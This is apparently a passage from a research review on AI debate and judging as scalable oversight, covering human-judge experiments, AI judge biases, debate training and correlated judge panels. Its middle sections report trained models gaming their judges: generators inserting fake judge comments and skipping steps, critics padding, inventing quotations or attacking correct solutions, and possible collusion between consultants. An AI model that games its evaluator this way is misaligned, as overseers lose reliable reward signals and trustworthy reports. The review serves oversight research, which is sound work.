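Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a topic many people feel strongly about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant, and could cite reference sources.

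Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate did better than consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The experiment is also a weaker test of belief bias than it seems. Before debate, people with mainstream views were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%, so their outlook hardly predicted their mistakes on these claims. Their confidence in each answer is more informative, since debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with confidence below 40 out of 100, but only 33.3% of those held with confidence above 70.

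The reported figures from both experiments make it possible to work out how often judges corrected wrong answers and how often they gave up right ones:

| Experiment and protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

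Judges kept more of their right answers with debate than with consultancy, probably because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time with no opponent to object. Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy did in either experiment.

Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right 83.9% of the time after a consultant argued for the truth, and 37.4% of the time after one argued for a falsehood. If a consultant is right on a share $m$ of questions, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

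$$0.839m+0.374(1-m)$$

This exceeds the 70.1% from debate once $m$ is above about 0.70. With a consultant that is right nine times in ten, the judges would score about 79%, which is still less than the 90% they would get by always deferring to it. On average accuracy alone, debate looks like a poor way to use a mostly reliable model. Debate is useful when the model is wrong, because the same judges would then score perhaps about 70% with debate, compared with 37% with the consultant.

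### When one side plays to the judge's biases

The debaters in these experiments had no instructions to exploit particular biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues told one side at a time to do so. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Both debaters had the whole story, and neither could invent facts.

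In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four tactics: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge, committing logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or speaking at greater length. The manipulating side was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes its opponent. The other side's speeches stayed the same as in a plain version of the debate. Including the plain versions, there were 68 debates, and 369 people each judged one.

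The tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise evenly balanced case, a side would win 58.6% of the time if only it used a tactic.

| Tactic | Shift toward the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
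| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single tactic in the table had a statistically significant effect, but the study had too few judges per tactic to show which tactics work or which works best. Greater length also came with an extra supporting reason, so any effect it had might not have been due to presentation alone.

The researchers had also screened the manipulated debates by showing each one to six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary speech full of jargon. But training a debater would also reinforce whatever worked on its judge, so the screened debates may be closer to the case that matters for oversight. The result also suggests that tactics selected for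 their effect on AI judges can work on people.

The result on speaking order is harder to interpret. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so those last two stories may have been harder.

Recognising the tactic may have protected some judges. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Among people who gave an explanation, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to focus on physical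 evidence would make them more accurate.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Studies of one-sided persuasion give some idea of how much influence an opposing debater has to overcome. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a UK policy position before and after a written conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the topics in advance.

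The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated ($r=0.05$) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

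This was closer to consultancy than to debate. There was no opponent, and the questions were about policies, which have no ground truth. Still, the results suggest that an opponent is needed, because people rarely noticed false claims by themselves. They also suggest that length limits matter. Most of the debate experiments had them, and an opponent with 100 words could not answer 37 claims. The rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win would solve this problem in theory, but only if judges followed it.

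The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. This fading is less reassuring for oversight, because developers may train on a judge's verdict long before the judge reconsiders it.

### Do the results conflict?

Carro et al. and Rahman et al. compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu et al. compared verdicts on different versions of a debate without asking what people thought beforehand, so they did not test whether debate helps. A debate can give judges facts they lacked, and the way it is presented can still influence their verdict.

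Suppose a plain debate raises accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, as it did for Carro and colleagues, and a tactic used by one side shifts verdicts by 8.6 points. Accuracy would rise further to 66.2% if only the honest debater used the tactic, but fall to 49.0% if only the dishonest one did, losing about half of the gain from debate. These figures come from different tasks, so they only illustrate the possible scale. If both sides used the tactic, the effects might cancel out, or the style might distract judges from the facts. Liu and colleagues never manipulated both sides of the same debate.

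It is unclear whether the gains came from facts. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model may argue badly for a falsehood. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have argued more persuasively for wrong answers in the consultancy experiment by Carro and colleagues. Of the 41 judges who started out right, 18 gave up their answer, although the consultant should have been arguing against that answer only about half the time. This makes it less likely that debate worked only because the dishonest side argued badly, but it doesn't show whether facts or style made the difference.

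To separate them, a study would need to record each judge's answer beforehand and then assign judges at random to conditions that differ in one respect:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A plain list of the evidence, compared with the question alone | The value of the facts |
| A plain debate, compared with the list | The value of hearing the two sides answer each other |
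| A debate in which one side uses a tactic, compared with the plain debate | The influence of presentation |
| A debate in which both sides use the tactic, compared with the plain debate | Whether the effects cancel out |

Every condition would have to present the same facts, except the one that shows judges only the question, and independent readers would need to check that longer or more technical speeches had not added any. The study would also need many more than four cases, with the speaking order varied within each one. It should include unscreened debates, since screened debates alone can't show how much a typical tactic matters.

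It would also need more judges than the 80 per tactic that Liu and colleagues planned for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points in evenly balanced cases, a study would need about 260 judges per tactic, half seeing the tactic used on one side and half on the other. Testing whether a tactic loses its effect once judges have all the facts would require even more judges, because it means measuring a difference between two shifts.

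## What happens when the judge is an AI model and debaters are trained to win?

An AI judge can score every output in a large training run, even when a single attempt at a task is millions of tokens long, but its systematic errors then affect the whole run.

### How biased are AI judges?

An AI judge may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured the first two biases, among others, in old and new models. They showed judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and counted how many verdicts changed. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they see the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted such changes from the count.

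After this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges. For each of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most 6.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalised it, even when the padded answer was better. A test that pads only the worse answer would not reveal this bias, because the penalty would look like good judgment.

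Emotional tone sways judges as much as before. The effect was also large in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. When an AI model rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so bias may not explain the whole fall. Typed models are about 37 times cheaper than ordinary 2026 judges, which makes them tempting for training, but all eight that the researchers tested had a position bias.

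The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and average the results. Suppose a judge would give answer A a 60% chance of being better, but adds 10 points to whichever answer comes first. It gives A 70% when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, so the average is 60%. Telling the typed models to ignore the order did not remove their bias. Swapping doubles the number of judgments and does not correct for bias from tone, because an answer has the same tone in either position. It also cannot help when the judge sees only one answer.

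Self-preference is harder to measure, since a judge may favour its own model family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying who wrote an answer bias verdicts, so hiding them is a sensible precaution, though a judge may still favour a familiar style. Lukassen and colleagues did not test self-preference, so their figures do not show whether it has shrunk along with position bias.

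A judge's bias matters most if debaters learn to exploit it during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw a model would exploit first from how often the model already produced the relevant output and how often the judge accepted it.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind team tested debate with AI judges weaker than the debaters, using reading, mathematics, programming, logic and image questions. Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In that setting, a debater cannot win by quoting text the judge can't see and has to help the judge reason.

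*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps in this harder setting. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. After further speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, and with a judge that sees only the solution.

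Since a judge that always agrees can score well on plain accuracy in open consultancy, the researchers calculated a score called F1 for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

They then averaged the two scores to get the macro-F1. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge always agrees with the solution, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because it never identifies a wrong solution.

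In June 2026 the researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which gives these macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
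| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows, with gains in plain accuracy of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In mathematics, however, the gpt-oss judge did about as well when it saw only the solution, with no arguments, as it did with debate, so the critic seems only to have undone the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence.

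Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the first version of the study, the judges that benefited from debate checked the solution for themselves in at least 91% of the debates that reviewers examined. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates. When a critic was present, this judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

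The researchers describe this as a capability threshold that a judge must pass. The threshold varies by task, since the gpt-oss judge improved on its consultancy results in mathematics but not in programming. A threshold would also fit Carro and colleagues' finding that some weaker AI judges did not correct themselves through debate. However, the researchers tested few pairings, and the more capable models differed from the others in many ways. Even judges above the threshold relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of this difference.

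A single critique gave the judge almost all of the benefit, and further speeches did not help. The critic in these experiments had not been trained to win and could agree with a good solution.

### Training a generator and a critic against each other

Early work on training debaters used reading questions with two possible answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when debaters had practised against copies of themselves. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate would also stop a model from learning to exploit its judge. They used competition mathematics problems, where they could check the final answers, and hid those answers from the judge.

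One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both sides. Training worked as follows:

1. As the generator, the model writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The judge is frozen, meaning that it does not learn during training.
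4. The generator's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles, and the process repeats.

After training, the developers keep only the generator's first answer. The critic's role is to make the reward more accurate, so Kenton and colleagues do not mind if it argues one-sidedly, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers.

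The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge scored solutions without seeing a critique. In the other, the reward came from the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

They tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts: right answers the judge accepts ($a$), wrong answers it accepts ($b$), right answers it rejects ($c$) and wrong answers it rejects ($d$).

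$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores about 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and that a judge goes from careful checking to accepting nearly everything:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 67 of 75 | 17 of 25 | 84% | 0.57 |
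| Lenient judge | 74 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 76% | 0.17 |

Accuracy falls by only 8 points, although the judge has almost stopped catching wrong answers. The fall in MCC makes the problem much clearer.

### What debate prevented

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

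$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap between an unaided judge and true labels.

The 45% is less precise than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another and the upper limit comes from a single training run. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because developers cannot see when accuracy peaks on a task without known answers and so would not know when to stop training.

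The judge's MCC fell steadily in the runs without debate. The generator learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

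Developers could filter out a trick as crude as a fake verdict, so debate might have a smaller advantage over a better-defended judge. Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge by asking the generator to number its steps and by asking the judge to compare two solutions. Neither worked, and the generator exploited the judge that compared solutions even faster than the ordinary one.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in much smaller models doing school mathematics without a critic. One judge went from accepting 62% of the model's answers to accepting 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. Wang also questions the idea that a judge becomes easier to exploit as the model it scores catches up with it. In one planned comparison, a model fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner than a stronger model fooled a stronger judge, although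 the first judge had the larger lead over its model. How well a judge could tell correct answers from incorrect ones before training predicted how badly the model eventually fooled it. With 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not fully separate the effect of this ability from that of the judge's lead, and only one of the judges was smaller than the model it scored.

### How critics exploited the judge

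Debate gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic began writing much longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Accuracy then collapsed. When the critic nearly always wins, right and wrong solutions both receive almost no reward, so the generator no longer learns to prefer the right ones.

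This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 2026 judges penalise padding, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an older and smaller model, and a long list of alleged errors is different from repetitive filler. The critic also has an advantage besides length, since it can tailor its attack to a solution the generator has already written.

Kenton and colleagues stabilised training by penalising critiques over a set length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. At 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy did not fall. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

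The limit did not make critics honest. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so late in training because agreeing earned no reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critique made this weaker judge more reliable and the generator more accurate. Extra speeches may therefore help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them in a single judgment.

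A further test suggests that the judge was a large part of the problem. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well when the researchers trained it with the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

### Why did another team see more judge hacking?

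In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), debate training also raised the accuracy of solutions, but the judge became worse at evaluating them. Critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final speech, when nobody could reply.

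Solutions can become more accurate even as the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most of the right solutions, yet they still receive three times as much reward on average, so training favours them. But the gap between the two acceptance rates may keep shrinking until it no longer provides a useful training signal.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems in their study, which left little room to improve, so they restricted its reasoning. Such easy problems could well encourage false criticism. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic has a real error to point out in only one case in ten, and must mislead the judge to win the rest.

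But easy problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critics exploited the judge on harder problems until they were limited to 150 words. Wells and colleagues allowed speeches of up to 768 tokens, which is several times longer. Their main judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also fairly weak, and the decline was slower and less extreme with a stronger one. Speech length and judge strength therefore seem at least as important as the choice of problems. An experiment that varied these factors one at a time could settle the matter, but nobody seems to have run one.

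The two results also partly agree. Both teams found that solutions improved and that critics tried to win through tone. A laboratory might tolerate dishonest critics if it used only the solutions, but they would be a serious problem if it also relied on the critiques to audit a finished system.

Developers might avoid some of these problems by not training the critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that a judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference.

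Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. The simulation used only 28 questions in its main tests and chose among existing outputs, so a model could not learn a trick that works on every question. Over a long training run, a generator might learn what an unchanging critic overlooks, which would be a reason to train the critic too. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

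### Can the two sides work together instead?

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposed removing the incentive to win. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

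The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. They compared disagreement resolution with debate, in which the consultants could not change sides, and with double consultancy, in which each argued without seeing the other's case. These were the average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
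| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the better consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. The average gain was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as consultants, and 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Debate did very badly, considering that picking one of the two consultants' answers at random would have been right 50% of the time.

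The method works largely by taking the decision away from the judge. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and one judge, examined more closely, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When both consultants settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught the mistake. A developer who knew which consultant was better could have gotten slightly better results by always accepting that consultant's first answer.

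The advantage over debate also disappeared with more capable judges. With the GPT-4o and Claude consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones. This supports joint inquiry mainly when the judge can contribute little and the consultants are trustworthy.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason in good faith. They did not train models with the method, and training could undermine this assumption. If a judge accepts almost any answer both consultants agree on, and developers reward the consultants for accepted answers, the easiest strategy may be to agree quickly, whether or not the answer is right. Debate is less vulnerable to this because one side loses whenever the other wins, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it also fails if the two systems collude.

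## Do panels of judges cancel one another's errors?

Most of the experiments so far used one judge at a time. A panel is harder to fool than a single judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be far more reliable than the individual voters. His theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If nine judges each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

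The same arithmetic works against judges who are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a question is misleading, and each of nine independent judges has only a 40% chance of answering it correctly. The chance that at least five of them do so is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.4)^k(0.6)^{9-k}\approx 0.27$$

so the panel does worse than any of its members would alone. Some questions mislead people far more than this. On card problems like the one about Mary's ace, at least 90% of people drew the wrong conclusion. If nine people voted independently on a problem that fools 90% of them, the majority would be right about once in 1,100 times.

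A judge who is usually right can still be unreliable on certain kinds of question. Suppose that 80% of questions are ordinary ones, which each judge gets right 90% of the time, and 20% are misleading ones, which each judge gets right 40% of the time. Every judge is then right on 80% of questions overall. If errors were independent across the whole set, nine such judges would reach 98%. In fact the panel does much less well:

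| Panel size | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 85.3% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

As judges are added beyond five, the panel loses more correct answers on the misleading questions than it gains on the ordinary ones. A very large panel is no more accurate than one judge, but it is nearly unanimous on the ordinary questions and has a clear majority for the wrong answer on the misleading ones.

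The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between Condorcet's two conditions. Over a broad mix of questions, judges are probably right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Within one narrow kind of question, their errors may be independent, but they may also be wrong most of the time. Secret ballots do not resolve this, because judges who have never met can still rely on the same misleading evidence or flawed method.

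### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Statisticians measure shared errors with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if two judges' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example above, each judge is wrong on 20% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4% of questions if their errors were independent and on 20% if their errors were identical, a difference of 16 percentage points. They are both wrong on 8%, which is 4 points above the rate for independent errors, so $\rho = 4/16 = 0.25$.

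For $K$ judges with error rate $\varepsilon$ and the same correlation between every pair, the share of wrong votes has a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]}{K}$$

Without correlation, the part in square brackets would be 1. The panel's average vote therefore varies as much as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine judges are worth three independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.25, and two if it is about 0.44. Adding judges can never raise the number above $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.44 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

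The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces variation in the panel's vote, but it doesn't predict accuracy. Coin tosses are independent of every judge, so replacing some judges with coin tosses would raise the number of effective votes while making the verdicts worse.

### Nine AI judges and about two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones.

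The panel got 72.0% of the items right. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. The average judge scored 67.5%, so voting helped, but the best judge alone scored 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A developer without ground truth might not know which judge is best, and a panel at least avoids the risk of choosing a poor one.

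Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. When human annotators disagree about whether one sentence implies another, a model may have a good reason to choose the less popular answer, and other models may choose it for the same reason. But the correlation was even higher, at 0.44, when the models chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a benchmark with more clear-cut labels. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the correlation among current models could differ.

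Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found a similarly small benefit with small open models that judged answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. They tried every panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. This difference could easily be due to chance, even with almost 65,000 judgments. The judges were also given a reference answer, which makes the task easier than most oversight.

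Unanimous agreement among Kohli's nine judges was much weaker evidence than it appeared. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. A laboratory that combines several safety tests faces the same problem if the tests miss the same failures. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

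Judges can also disagree often and still share a bias. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of 60 debates, yet it chose the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time. The researchers had tried to pick balanced topics and could not explain the preference. The debates had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so the opposing side may simply have argued better.

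### What voting and discussion added after a debate

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also estimated the effect of voting, by making group decisions out of answers that people had given individually in the debate and discussion experiments. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it, the highest result for human judges in the study. Both gains were statistically significant.

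Most of that gain came from the debates, which raised the same people's average individual accuracy from about 47% (41.3% in one experiment and 52.0% in the other) to 61.3%. After the debates, plain voting was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average judge, and confidence-weighted voting about four. Before the debates, when people were wrong slightly more often than right, majority voting made the result worse, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts.

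Carro and colleagues separately tested discussion by having groups of two to four people read a debate, give their answers and then talk for 3–10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists discussion between raters as an open research question and cites an earlier experiment, by Navajas and colleagues, in which discussion greatly improved collective accuracy. The two results are compatible because Navajas and colleagues combined the conclusions of several groups, whereas Carro and colleagues looked at what each person believed after talking in one group.

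The researchers set up panels of three or seven AI judges and told each judge to start from either a right or a wrong general belief. Each panel had a majority of one, which held the right belief half the time, so accuracy started fairly close to 50% by design. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In others, the judges were drawn from five models and told to adopt different demographic backgrounds.

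Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the change was not statistically significant. Requiring three identical judges to reach a consensus significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three under any protocol.

The judges who changed their answers were mostly those in the minority. In panels of three identical judges that did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges switched during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges switched. Whether this helped depended on who gave way:

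| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical judges, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, though the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant only with seven judges. The result in identical panels may have arisen because wrong answers were more persuasive to copies of the same model, or because the judges held on more firmly to the wrong beliefs the researchers had assigned them.

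The diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity mattered. It also did not test voting in diverse panels, where judges might make different mistakes without pressure to conform. Laddha and colleagues found that discussion among three judges lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried, including one with different models. It therefore seems safer to record each judge's vote before discussion begins.

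### Debate by jury

Voudouris proposes debate by jury, in which several people judge each debate instead of one, as a partial remedy for a judge's systematic errors. It helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

Suppose that a jury consists of people picked at random, and that a debater can choose between two misleading claims. One fools 30% of people and the other fools 60%. These are the chances that each claim wins the verdict:

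| Share of people fooled | One juror | Nine jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | Less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 98% |

A large jury will almost never accept a false claim that fools fewer than half of people, but will almost certainly accept one that fools more than half. Enlarging the jury therefore helps if the debater can't find a claim that fools a majority. If the debater can find one, training will favour it, and adding jurors will make it earn reward more reliably. A jury therefore protects well against individual quirks but poorly against errors that most people make, such as the illusory inferences.

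The human results from Carro and colleagues are mildly encouraging for juries, but their debaters argued for assigned statements rather than searching for claims that would fool the panel. The results therefore apply to typical debates, while a jury used in training would have to withstand the most misleading claims a debater could find.

### Finding judges who make different mistakes

Choosing models from different companies seems to help very little. In Kohli's main test, the error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. This may be because the best models make fewer careless mistakes, so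 their remaining errors fall on the same hard items.

Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels and sampling more randomly didn't help much either, leaving the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

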